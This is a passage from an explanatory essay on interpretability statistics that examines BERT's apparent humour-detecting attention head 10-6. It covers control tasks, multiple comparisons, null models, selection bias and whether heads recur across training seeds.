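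The researchers then scored the individual heads again, still by where each word's largest attention weight went. The table shows F1 scores, with standard deviations across the ten runs:

| Heads | Before fine-tuning | After control task | After negation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, head 8-4 | 53.8 | 53.1 ± 6.7 | 67.7 ± 7.9 |
| BERT-base, average | 9.0 | 9.0 ± 0.4 | 11.1 ± 1.2 |
| RoBERTa-base, average | 12.1 | 12.0 ± 0.5 | 13.4 ± 1.4 |
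| BERT-large, average | 5.9 | 8.3 ± 0.2 | 8.0 ± 2.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, average | 9.4 | 11.5 ± 1.3 | 13.2 ± 2.7 |

Head 8-4 improved by 13.9 points with negation training and lost 0.7 with control training. Since both groups started from the same pre-trained model, the starting score cancels when one change is subtracted from the other:

(67.7 − 53.8) − (53.1 − 53.8) = 67.7 − 53.1 = 14.6

The control training lowered head 8-4's precision from 76.2 to 65.0 and raised its recall from 41.5 to 47.5, so its F1 score barely changed. Learning arbitrary labels on these sentences therefore changes the head without making it better at negation.

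The ten runs matter because scores varied widely between models. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a single negation model would score lower on head 8-4 than a single control model about 8% of the time. With ten models of each kind, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

BERT-large's results best show why a control task is needed. Its average score rose from 5.9 to 8.0 with negation training, but it rose to 8.3 with arbitrary labels. Without the control, the first increase would have looked like evidence that the heads had learned about negation. RoBERTa-large scored higher after negation training than after control training, but the difference was not significant. Both large models were still very good at the task itself, with F1 scores above 95. Like BERT-PS, which must recognise jokes without a laughing head, they may represent negation in some other way.

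A head that has learned about negation in general should also work on other texts. Zhao and Bethard therefore ranked the 144 heads of BERT-base by F1 on the Holmes stories and again on a collection of film, book and product reviews, which had different rules for marking negation. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.415 before fine-tuning, 0.409 after the control task and 0.516 after the negation task. Ignoring ties, about 71% of all pairs of heads were in the same order in both rankings before fine-tuning, 70% after control training and 76% after negation training. So at least part of what the heads learned from the stories carried over to the reviews.

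In BERT-large, tau was 0.482 before fine-tuning, 0.530 after negation training and 0.006 after control training. Most of the gap between the two fine-tuned models arose because control training destroyed consistency that the heads already had, perhaps because the model had memorised the arbitrary labels perfectly and reorganised its heads to do so. Training on arbitrary labels is therefore not always a neutral baseline, and comparing negation training with the control alone would exaggerate its effect here. Researchers should report the pre-trained model's score as well.

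The heads that were best at negation before fine-tuning were generally not the ones that improved most. In BERT-base, the correlation between a head's initial score and its improvement averaged only 0.085 and was significant in five of ten runs. In the other three models, it was slightly negative. This is a little surprising because the gradient formula suggests that a head that already gives the right word some attention can learn fastest. F1 may hide part of this effect, because it depends only on where the largest weight goes, not on its size. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a head such as 10-6, which did not stand out before fine-tuning, could become the strongest.

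The negation results are less striking than the humour result. Head 8-4 was already good at negation before fine-tuning, whereas head 10-6 seems to have become a specialist during fine-tuning. The negation models also received a label for every word, and braces marked the negation word in their input, while BERT-1S had only one label per headline. But the evidence that training on the task caused the change is much stronger for head 8-4 than for head 10-6.

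### A control task for headlines

A similar test of head 10-6 would use the same headlines with arbitrary labels. The labels should still follow a rule, because random labels would leave the model with nothing to learn except individual examples. The two headlines in a pair should also keep opposite labels. As described earlier, training on such pairs pushes attention toward the changed words, and the control should show how much of the pattern this effect alone can produce.

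One way to do this is to toss a coin once for every word that appears as a modified or replacement token, and assign it permanently to group A or group B. Each headline then gets the label of its changed word. If "jail" and "golf" land in group A, and "museum" and "sex" in group B, the labels are:

| Headline | Humour label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| City opens new art jail | Funny | A |
| City opens new art museum | Serious | B |
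| Tiger Woods announces return to sex | Funny | B |
| Tiger Woods announces return to golf | Serious | A |

In about half of all pairs, both words would land in the same group. We would have to leave out these pairs, as well as pairs where a player only deleted words, because the serious headline then has no changed word. If a player changed several words, the last one could decide the label. Perhaps 5,000 to 6,000 of the 18,832 training pairs would remain. For a fair comparison, a new copy of BERT-1S would have to learn the humour labels from the same reduced set.

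Being funny makes a headline no more likely to be in group A, so a model can learn the control labels only by remembering words. But some words, such as "sex", may be so common among the jokes that a single coin toss links humour to one of the groups. Drawing new groups for each of ten runs would average out such links. As in the negation study, researchers should check the control models' accuracy on words seen in training, because whether a control model has a specialised head matters only if it has learned its task.

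Researchers would then calculate the four averages for every head, with groups A and B in place of funny and serious. If no head in the control models attended strongly to the changed words, that would be good evidence that the behaviour of head 10-6 depends on the humour labels. If a head attended to the changed words in both groups, training on near-identical pairs would be enough to produce this attention, and only the stronger attention in funny headlines would still need explaining.

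The result that would cast the most doubt on the humour account is a head that attended to the changed words in group A but not in group B. Such a head would look just like head 10-6, though its words share only a label. Head 10-6 could then simply have learned a list of words that usually appear in funny headlines. The test proposed earlier, with funny words that never appeared in training, would help to distinguish these explanations, with this control head as a baseline. The control head could not recognise new group A words, because a coin toss decided which words belong to the group. If head 10-6 has learned more than a list, it should do clearly better on new funny words.

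It would also be useful to test a model fine-tuned to sort the same headlines by topic, such as politics or sport. Both versions of a headline usually have the same topic, so this task would not push attention toward the changed words in the same way. Zhao and Bethard suggest comparing tasks that vary in their relevance to the feature. For humour, these could range from topic through sentiment to sarcasm. If heads like 10-6 appeared for sarcasm but not for topic, the feature would probably be something that satire and sarcasm share, such as a mismatch between literal and intended meaning.

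## Picking one head out of 144: chance and selection

The researchers noticed head 10-6 because it stood out among 144 heads. With that many heads, a few will look specialised by chance, and the one that looks most specialised often does so partly by chance.

### Many heads, many chances

A head with no real effect still has a 5% chance of passing a significance test at the 5% level. That risk is acceptable for one head chosen in advance. But if all 144 heads are tested and none has a real effect, the expected number of false alarms is 144 × 0.05 = 7.2, or 1.4 at the 1% level. This is called the multiple comparisons problem. If the heads were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be more than 99.9% at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴) and 76% at the 1% level.

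The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each head then needs a p-value of at most 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. The correction also works when heads behave alike, though it is stricter than necessary in that case.

To apply this to head 10-6, we need the number of headlines behind its score of 37%, which *Laughing Heads* does not give. The earlier estimate was about 600, so 500 is a slightly cautious assumption. If a head picked tokens at random, it would be right 8% of the time, and the standard error of its score would be

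√(0.08 × 0.92 / 500) = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. The corrected threshold lies 3.4 standard errors above 8%, at about 12%. Head 10-6 is 24 standard errors above 8%, so luck of this kind can't explain its score.

This conclusion would hold even if the assumptions were somewhat wrong. Many satirical headlines have several serious versions, so the same funny headline may be counted several times, with the head making the same pick each time. If the 500 headlines included only about 200 different ones, the threshold would rise to about 14%. Also counting the paired model's 144 heads would barely change the threshold.

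By the same arithmetic, a score of 11% or 12% would have meant little. If all 144 heads picked at random, the best would typically score about 11%, which is as good as the simple rules the researchers tried.

### Heads do not pick at random

The calculation rules out only that head 10-6 attends to tokens at random, which hardly any head in a trained model does. Heads attend more to certain positions, word classes and special tokens, and some of these patterns help to find the modified word without any sensitivity to humour. A head that always attended to the last token would score 12%, which is at the threshold.

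More data would make this problem worse. With 5,000 headlines, the threshold would drop to about 9%, and the last-token head would pass easily. Almost any head can be distinguished from random picking with a large enough sample, so the baseline rules are a more useful comparison than the 8%.

Shuffling provides another check and requires no further training. Researchers could group the headlines by length and, within each group, randomly reassign the positions of the modified tokens. They would then count how often the positions the head selected match the reassigned ones. A head that always attends to the last token would score about the same as before, so its original score would not be evidence that it detects jokes. A head that does detect jokes would score much lower. However, a head that attends to nouns would also lose some of its score, because the modified word is usually a noun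 and the reassigned position often holds something else.

A shuffle is informative only if it leaves such habits intact. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, R A and Honnavar, 2026) studied networks that solve equations from physics, looking for internal features that follow a physical quantity across space and time. It rejected shuffling the quantity's values across points because this destroys their smoothness. Any such network computes smooth functions, so every quantity studied passed the test easily. Choosing a random token as the null hypothesis has a similar flaw, because it removes the effects of position and grammar along with those of the joke.

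### Choosing a head and scoring it on the same headlines

Suppose each of the 144 heads would find the modified token in 12% of all possible headlines. The highest-scoring head would find it in about 16% of a sample of 500 headlines, or about 25% of a sample of 50, but its score would fall back to around 12% on new headlines. Choosing the head with the highest score also selects for luck, so its score on the data used to choose it is too high on average.

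Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, reported the score of the best of BERT-large's 384 heads for each of 15 grammatical relations. For clausal subjects, as in "What she said surprised me", the best head scored 48.1% before fine-tuning and 63.0% after fine-tuning on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. All the scores for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so there were apparently only 27 examples, and the 15-point gain amounts to four of them. The best head after fine-tuning may also be a different head from the best one before. Htut and colleagues see a tendency to follow long-distance relations after this fine-tuning. A smaller gain on another type of clause supports this, but the result for clausal subjects adds little evidence.

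The remedy is to choose the head on one set of data and report its score on another. For humour, researchers could find the best head on the validation pairs and then measure only that head on the test pairs. They would then be testing a single head, so they would not need to correct for comparing 144 heads.

It is unclear whether *Laughing Heads* did this. The abstract describes the head as recognising the funny words in test sentences, and the researchers averaged their measure of attention change over the test set. But the front page of the code repository does not specify which data they used to choose head 10-6 or to compute the 37%, so they may have used the test set for both. The pattern also held on the high-quality pairs, which partially checks it on new data if those pairs don't overlap with the test set.

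Choosing and scoring head 10-6 on the same headlines would probably have inflated its score only slightly. A score of 37% on 500 headlines has a standard error of 2.2 points, so even a large chance error would add only a few points. Selection inflates scores most when many heads are nearly tied, because chance then determines which one ranks first. Head 10-6 was clearly ahead of the other heads, so it would probably have ranked first anyway.

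Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, uses a proper split to study GPT-2 small, which also has 144 heads. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Huang disabled each head in turn and measured how much the model's log-probability for the correct word fell. Huang used half of the 200 examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and the other half to measure them again. The rankings of the 144 heads were almost identical in the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the second half, the chosen heads had an average effect of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five.

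The heads Huang disabled may not be specific to copying. Huang subtracted the effect of disabling them on arithmetic questions from the effect on copying, then compared the difference with that for random heads. The p-value was 0.078, and it rose to 0.274 in a larger rerun planned in advance. Testing on new data can show that a head's effect is stable, but not that it is specific to one task, because a head that matters for every task will also have a stable effect.

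The new data must also differ in content from the data used to select the head. If the random split in *Laughing Heads* put the same satirical headline in both the validation and the test set, the head would receive the same input twice. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of heads that copy names, avoids this by using different names and sentence templates for its final measurements.

Splitting the data does not protect against a poor choice of score. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the heads of a model that answers questions about images by how much they attended to the relevant part of the picture. Rankings from two random halves of the data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. But when they measured attention from different tokens, such as the last token of the prompt or the words of the question, typically only 49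 of the top 100 stayed the same. The grids in *Laughing Heads* average attention from all tokens. A grid of attention from [CLS] alone might have pointed to a different head, regardless of the number of headlines used.

### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, activity in some places in the salmon's brain significantly predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for multiple comparisons, to show that this mistake can produce false positives.

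Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. (One of them, Maxime Peyrard, was also the first author of *Laughing Heads*.) Their equivalent of the salmon was a BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. They gave it 300 texts from film reviews and averaged its token vectors for each text. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was favourable. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance on texts it was not trained on.

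The two findings probably have different causes. The vectors of 300 texts can vary in up to 299 independent directions, so testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 15 false positives on average. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove most of these, but it would not remove the probe's success. Random layers scramble the information about which words a text contains but don't erase it, so a probe can still learn that texts containing "awful" tend to be unfavourable, even if BERT has learned nothing.

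Méloux and colleagues then compared ordinary pre-trained BERT with 100 randomly initialised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the pre-trained model predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers showed only a trend towards a difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. Guessing was too easy a baseline, much as picking a random token from a headline is.

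A random attention head can also benefit from word identity. Its weights give some words keys that match its queries better, for reasons unrelated to meaning. Among 144 such heads, one may happen to attend more to several words that are common in jokes.

### Counting null models

To guard against such findings, Méloux and colleagues propose putting a number of null models through exactly the same analysis as the real one. A null model is one known to lack the mechanism in question. If there are B of them, the p-value is

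p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 counts the real model as one of the B + 1 models. If it were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any rank, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is also the lowest p-value the test can give. With 19 null models, p can't fall below 0.05, and with 99 it can't fall below 0.01, however large the gap in scores.

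Testing each of the 144 heads separately in this way would be expensive. To reach the Bonferroni level of 0.05/144, researchers would need at least 2,879 null models. It is much cheaper to use the best head's score in each model:

1. Score all 144 heads in each null model and keep the highest score.
2. Compare the 37% of head 10-6 with these highest scores.
3. Calculate p from the formula.

If the best heads in 19 null models scored between 11% and 22%, p would be 1/20 = 0.05. If one of them had reached 40%, p would be 2/20 = 0.10. Each null model has the same 144 chances as the real one to produce a high-scoring head by luck, so this comparison already allows for the number of heads and for any tendency of heads to behave alike. Even 99 fine-tuned null models would be feasible, since Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BERT 2,100 times.

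The null models should also go through any other search that the researchers carried out. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4 31B, identified four heads that mattered for several tasks and found that all four were among the top 38 of 192 heads on a score for copying text. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.0013, but the researchers could have chosen other scores and cut-offs. When they repeated the test with random rankings, using the best combination of score and cut-off for each, the probability rose to 0.013, which was still low enough to support the finding.

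Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 ways of selecting heads and compared each resulting set with 20 random sets of heads from the same layers. The formula for the lowest possible p-value is the same as when the controls are other models, so the minimum was 1/21, or 0.048. Multiplying by 12 to correct for the number of tests raised it to 0.57. For the two most important sets, they therefore drew 250 random sets, which lowered the minimum to 1/251 and the corrected value to 0.048.

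Both sets beat all 250 controls, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. The corrected p-value is just under 0.05 only because the number of controls limits how small it can be. Researchers should also report the size of the gap, since the p-value alone makes it look small.

Comparing head 10-6 with random heads would be a poor control if the comparison used the same score used to pick it out. The top-scoring head of 144 always gets p = 1/144, or about 0.007, even if every head in the model is useless.

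### Which null model to use

Null models differ in which habits they share with the real one, and in how many of them researchers can obtain:

| Null model | Habits its heads have | How many are available |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | Hardly any | Any number, without training |
| BERT before fine-tuning | Those learned from ordinary text | One |
| BERT fine-tuned on shuffled labels | Those, plus general effects of further training | Any number, with one training run each |

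A model with random weights is the easiest baseline to beat. In a BERT-large with random weights, Htut and colleagues found that the best of 384 heads scored only between 11% and 22% on each relation. Always picking the word at the most common distance did better on 14 of the 15 relations. For linking adjectives to nouns, the best head scored 84.0% in ordinary BERT, compared with 11.1% in the random model and 78.7% for the distance rule. The large gap between ordinary BERT and the random model is weaker evidence of a specialist than it looks, because a random model has no tendency to attend to neighbouring words, and a head with that tendency alone can beat it without tracking grammar.

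BERT already has such habits before fine-tuning, but there is only one standard BERT-base to compare against, so the formula can't give a p-value below 1/2. Researchers can instead run the same headlines through the model before and after fine-tuning, and test whether the head finds the modified token in more of them afterwards. This test accounts for chance in the choice of headlines but not in the training run.

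Fine-tuning on shuffled labels controls for both pre-training and the general effects of further training. For humour, a coin toss could decide whether to swap the labels "funny" and "serious" within each pair of headlines, so that the two headlines keep opposite labels. Each new set of coin tosses would give another null model. As noted earlier, the weakness is that the model has no rule to learn.

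A control task avoids this. One could train 19 control models, each with a new random assignment of words to groups, and take the best head from each. This would be a much harder test for head 10-6 than 19 random networks. If none of those heads reached 37%, then pre-training, learning word lists from near-identical pairs, and the choice among 144 heads would all be unlikely explanations for head 10-6's result.

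For each equation, Patil and colleagues used five untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations as null models, and required a result to exceed 95% of the null scores. In a network trained on the Burgers equation, which describes how shock waves form, they could read off one term of the equation with a score of 0.66 out of 1, while 95% of the null networks scored below 0.08. The copies of BERT fine-tuned on topic or sentiment, proposed earlier, could serve as null models for humour.

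### Why passing is a low bar

Méloux and colleagues call the correction of dead-salmon findings "a very low bar". If a head beats random networks, training has produced something that the analysis can detect, but the researcher may still have described it incorrectly. Heads that respond to jokes, to words that don't fit or to grim words could all beat every random network.

They trace the difficulty to what statisticians call non-identifiability, where the available observations fit several explanations equally well. In their simplest example, a system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either holds a 1. The output always equals the input, so the system could be working through A, through B, or through both. More inputs can't settle which, because all three explanations predict every output correctly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle it either,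 because A alone and B alone are equally simple. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 does help. The output becomes 1, but the explanation based on B alone predicts 0. The same test on B rules out A alone.

Headlines on which the competing accounts of head 10-6 make different predictions, such as a serious report of a death toll, would distinguish between them. More headlines of the kind already tested might lower the p-value, but they would fit the accounts equally well.

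Méloux and colleagues exempt from their demands exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses. Searching grids of 144 heads for something striking is exploratory, and it led to a much more specific hypothesis than the researchers could have stated beforehand. Because that hypothesis is about one head and one behaviour, a test on new headlines would need no correction for the other 143 heads.

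## Does the head come back when training is repeated?

Testing head 10-6 on new headlines could show whether it detects jokes beyond the original examples, but only in one trained copy of BERT. With another seed, a different head might have specialised, or none at all. The result would then describe one set of weights and show little about what humour training does to BERT. To find out, researchers have to repeat the training and look for the head again. Where they should look depends on how much of the training they repeat.

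### Two kinds of repeat

Repeating only the fine-tuning takes less compute than repeating the pre-training too. Head 10-6 then starts each run with the same pre-trained query, key and value matrices, so its label refers to the same head every time and a researcher can check the same cell of the grid after each run.

If researchers also repeat the pre-training from new random weights, a label such as 10-6 no longer identifies the same head. A layer adds up the contributions of its twelve heads, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping all the matrices of the sixth head with those of the second would leave the layer's output unchanged, so nothing in training ties a particular job to position six. A new BERT could have an excellent laughing head at 10-2, and someone who checked only 10-6 would wrongly report that it had disappeared.

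Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists several ways heads in two models can still correspond. They may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, interact with other parts of the model in similar ways, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Trott thinks the same function is probably the only strict requirement. A counterpart of head 10-6 would then be any head that attends to the modified token in funny headlines but not to the replacement token in serious ones.

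Matching heads by their job only works if the test sentences distinguish that job from simpler behaviour. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words. They measured how much attention a word like "lamb" gave to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated" or "friendly". In a model with 14 million parameters, the best head gave this cue an average attention weight of 0.76. But the cue always came directly before the ambiguous word, so a head that always attends to the previous word would also have matched. Rivière and Trott therefore also tested sentences with "kind of" between the two words, and sentences in which the cue was a different part of speech. The small model's heads did poorly on these sentences, while several heads in a model with 410 million parameters did well. A supposed counterpart of head 10-6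 should likewise have to outperform simple rules based on position and word class.

### New seeds for the same BERT

*Laughing Heads* calls the effect of head 10-6 "large and robust" and reports that it stays strong when the random seed changes. The paper does not give the number of seeds or the head's score in each run.

The claim is plausible, since all the runs start from the same pre-trained heads. But Hao and colleagues found that attention in the last layers can differ between runs, and the score of head 8-4 varied widely across the ten runs of the negation study, so the numbers behind the claim would be useful.

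The number of runs determines how much the claim can support. Suppose that the head appears in all of n runs. If it really failed to appear in a share f of all possible runs, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all with the head | Highest plausible failure rate |
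|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

After three successful runs, the head could still be missing more often than not. Twenty would make the claim fairly strong.

A full report would also name the best head in each run. If all twelve heads of layer 10 were equally likely to become the specialist, the probability of the same head being best in all five runs would be 1/12⁴, or about 1 in 20,000. If head 10-6 were best every time, that would mean pre-training had already made it more likely to specialise. It would also limit what the runs can show about BERT in general, because all five results would depend on the same starting weights.

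### DistilBERT and RoBERTa

The appendix to *Laughing Heads* repeats the analysis on two related models, both fine-tuned on single headlines. These are their accuracies:

| Model | Single headline, frozen | Single headline, fine-tuned | Pair, fine-tuned | Head like 10-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .536 | .645 | .766 | 10-6 |
| DistilBERT | .534 | .651 | .777 | 5-6, "to some extent" |
| RoBERTa | .575 | .649 | .755 | None |

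DistilBERT is a smaller BERT with 6 layers instead of 12. Its head 5-6 shows a similar pattern to BERT's head 10-6, though probably a weaker one. The colour scale of DistilBERT's grids ends at 0.12, compared with 0.20 for BERT. If the scale covers all the values, no head in DistilBERT gives the funny word an average attention above 0.12. *Laughing Heads* does not report how often head 5-6 picks the right word.

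DistilBERT is not independent of BERT, so this is not an independent replication. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, made it by distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". They copied the student's initial layers from BERT, "taking one layer out of two", instead of starting from random weights. They then trained it on BERT's original texts to fill in blanks, to predict the same probabilities as BERT and to produce vectors that point in similar directions to BERT's.

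The paper does not list the copied layers. Head 5-6 of DistilBERT began as a copy of BERT's head 10-6 if they were the even-numbered layers, or of head 9-6 if they were the odd-numbered ones. Its position suggests 10-6, because copying a layer keeps its heads in order, whereas an unrelated head would be in position six only one time in twelve. This is only a hint, but anyone could check it by comparing the heads' query and key matrices, since the weights of both models are public. Unless distillation changed them a great deal, the matrices of head 5-6 should still resemble those of the head it came from.

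If head 5-6 does descend from head 10-6, its behaviour is more like the result of another fine-tuning run, starting from weights altered by distillation, than an independent replication. It would still be informative, because whatever makes head 10-6 suited to finding jokes would have survived losing half the layers and a long period of further training. Sanh and colleagues also trained a student from random weights. It scored 3.69 points lower on GLUE, so the copied layers evidently helped DistilBERT. A humour head in that student would be better evidence, though not fully independent, because the student was still trained to imitate BERT.

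RoBERTa is a better test of independence because its developers pre-trained it separately. It has no laughing head, yet it labels single headlines about as accurately as BERT does (.649 against .645). The test set has 3,734 headlines, so each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between them. A model can therefore reach this accuracy without a laughing head.

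BERT-1S may still use its specialised head, since two models can solve the same task in different ways. RoBERTa may depend less on such a head. With frozen weights it already reached .575, and *Laughing Heads* notes that it was the only one of the three models to do better than chance before fine-tuning. Some of what BERT had to learn about satire may already have been present in RoBERTa's vectors. RoBERTa might also use several heads to find the funny word, none of which would stand out in a grid.

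Leaving DistilBERT aside, the humour study covers two pre-training runs. BERT's led to a laughing head, but RoBERTa's did not. RoBERTa's developers also trained it differently, so we can't tell whether it lacks the head because of that training or by chance. If it's chance, another BERT trained exactly like the original might lack the head too.

### Steady attention, unsteady importance

Prasanna and colleagues provide some of the best-known evidence that heads do not play the same part in every run. They fine-tuned BERT-base on nine GLUE tasks, with five seeds for each, and then pruned the models, removing the least important heads step by step. To measure importance, they multiplied each head's output by a switch that is 1 when the head is active and 0 when it is not. They then calculated how fast the loss would change if the switch moved slightly away from 1. In the notation used earlier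 for gradients, this gives

importance = average of |g_1 · o_1 + … + g_n · o_n|

where o_i is again the head's output for token i, g_i is its gradient, and the average runs over the examples. They removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads at a time, together with some of the small networks in the layers, for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance.

The surviving heads differed a lot between seeds. Prasanna and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

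kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement between runs and 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the task. If about half of the heads survived in each run, two runs would agree by chance on the outcome for 50% of heads, and these kappa values would correspond to agreement on only 58% to 66%.

This is compatible with the claim that head 10-6 persists, because a head can attend in the same way in every run and still vary in importance. Its attention depends on its queries and keys, but g_i also depends on the later layers and the classifier, which starts from new random weights in each run.

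In the earlier example, the output for "bites" was (7.6, 9.1). For this token alone, the importance is 0.91 if g is (0, −0.1). If another run ends with different later layers, so that g is (0.1, −0.1), the two terms nearly cancel and the importance is 0.15. The head has the same attention map and passes on the same vector in both runs, but its importance is about six times as high in the first.

Overlap between heads has a similar effect. If two heads carry much the same information, a model can lose either of them but not both. A tiny difference in their scores decides which one is pruned, and the other then becomes more important. Prasanna and colleagues found that most heads had low scores at every step and that many could have been pruned about equally well. Small random differences between runs are then enough to change which heads remain.

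Their other results also suggest that a head's importance is unrelated to its attention pattern. For most tasks, the components that survived in all five runs made up only 10% to 26% of the model's weights, yet a model reduced to them lost only about 10 points on average. The heads among them were no more likely than others to have the irregular attention maps that Kovaleva and colleagues thought might carry linguistic meaning (correlation 0.015). The mix of map types also hardly changed during fine-tuning.

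The low kappa therefore does not refute the claim about head 10-6, because Prasanna and colleagues compared which heads survived and did not check whether a given head attended to the same words in each run. But their result limits what the claim implies. Head 10-6 could attend to the funny word with every seed while the classifier relied on the head with only some seeds. To check this, researchers would have to disable the head in each run.

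### Starting again from random weights

The most direct evidence on new pre-training runs of BERT comes from the MultiBERTs, 25 BERT models trained in the same way with different seeds. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked how similar these models are. Two models can store the same information in different directions of their vector spaces, so comparing their vectors directly would be misleading. For each layer, Ren and colleagues therefore trained a reversible network to translate one model's sentence vectors into another's, and measured the distance that remained.

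The distance was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6 and rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 in layers 7 to 12. After fine-tuning, it reached 0.12 in the deepest layers. For attention weights, it was far smaller, between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and mostly stayed in that range after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that positions in a text interact in very similar ways across all the BERTs.

The measure reveals little about single heads, so this result only weakly supports the laughing head. The hundredfold gap may partly reflect a difference in scale, because most attention weights are small and the numbers in a vector can be much larger. The comparison also covers a whole layer at a time. A translation can mix information from several heads, so two layers may match closely even if no head in one has a counterpart in the other. If one head out of 144 specialised in some models but not in others, the average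 would hardly change.

Trott followed single heads in Pythia, a family of language models that, unlike BERT, predict text from left to right. Pythia's developers have released nine training runs with different seeds for each of the four model sizes in the study, along with copies saved during training. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token, one of the simplest jobs a head can have. A head's score was the average attention weight from each token to the one before it, measured on ten English stories.

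High-scoring heads appeared at nearly the same time in every model, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. When two models of the same size were trained from different seeds, their curves of the highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99. Trott describes the timing of these heads as systematic, but not their location. In the smallest model, the head usually formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

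A search for the laughing head in a new BERT should therefore cover all the layers, not just layer 10. The head may not reappear at all, though. Tracking the previous token is useful in nearly every text, and Trott chose this job because it should be among the easiest to find again. A head that recognises jokes in headlines has a much narrower use. If researchers saved copies of BERT-1S during fine-tuning, they could use Trott's method to check whether the head appears at the same point in training with every seed.

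Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how well heads recur without deciding on their jobs in advance. They trained 26 types of GPT-like model, with 50 seeds for each of the smaller types and 5 for each type with 12 layers. To calculate the stability of a head h in one model, they

1. gave the same 100 prompts to a second model;
2. measured the cosine similarity between the attention maps of h and each head in the same layer of the second model, averaged over the prompts;
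3. kept the similarity of the best match;
4. repeated this for all the other models and averaged the results.

Each head can match any head in its layer, so the order of the heads does not matter. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5 and was higher again in the last layers. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched one in the same layer, but those in the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

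A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because unrelated heads can also have similar attention maps. Suppose one head gives 80% of its attention to [SEP] and 20% to the funny word, while another gives 80% to [SEP] and 20% to a different word. Their cosine similarity is 0.64/0.68 = 0.94, although only the first head attends to the funny word. A search for the laughing head using this score would have to exclude [CLS] and [SEP] and use paired headlines as prompts.

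The trend across layers is more useful than the exact scores. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way up. Layer 10 of BERT is just past this range, at 83%, but the range may not apply to BERT because it is bidirectional. Longer prompts also lowered stability, so using short headlines would make a match somewhat easier to find.

Two other findings are relevant to RoBERTa. Adding weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable but barely changed the quality of the models' predictions. So a training setting with little effect on performance can affect whether a head recurs. The information that layers pass to each other was also much more stable than the heads that contribute to it. Ren and colleagues found something similar in BERT. They translated the final vectors of one fine-tuned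 model and fed them into another model's classifier, which was right 76% of the time on a task where guessing gives about 33%. Models can evidently reach similar results with different heads, as BERT and RoBERTa seem to do with humour.

Bali and colleagues also found that the deeper the layer, the more its unstable heads tend to matter relative to its other heads. The correlations are small and noisy, but they are a reason not to assume that the heads a model relies on most will reappear when training is repeated.

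### The humour experiment on 25 BERTs

None of these studies looks for a laughing head in a newly pre-trained BERT. Researchers could do this with the MultiBERTs by fine-tuning each of the 25 models on the single headlines from Unfun.me and looking for a matching head in each. Using five fine-tuning seeds per model, or 125 runs in total, would show how much the result varies with fine-tuning and how much with pre-training.

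In each run, the researchers would choose the best head on the validation headlines and score it on the test headlines, as proposed earlier for head 10-6. To count as a match, that head should score close to head 10-6's 37%, clearly beat the last-token rule and put little attention on the replacement token in serious headlines. The baseline would be the best head in the same model before fine-tuning, because some of the 25 models may already have a fairly good head at that stage.

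If all 25 models developed such a head, the calculation used earlier for seeds would put the highest plausible failure rate at 11%, and the laughing head would be a regular result of training BERT on these headlines. If none did, the head in the original BERT would be rare. If about half did, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%, but the accuracy of models with and without the head could be compared. These models would have the same design and training data, so a difference in accuracy between the two groups would be better evidence of the head's value than the comparison with RoBERTa.

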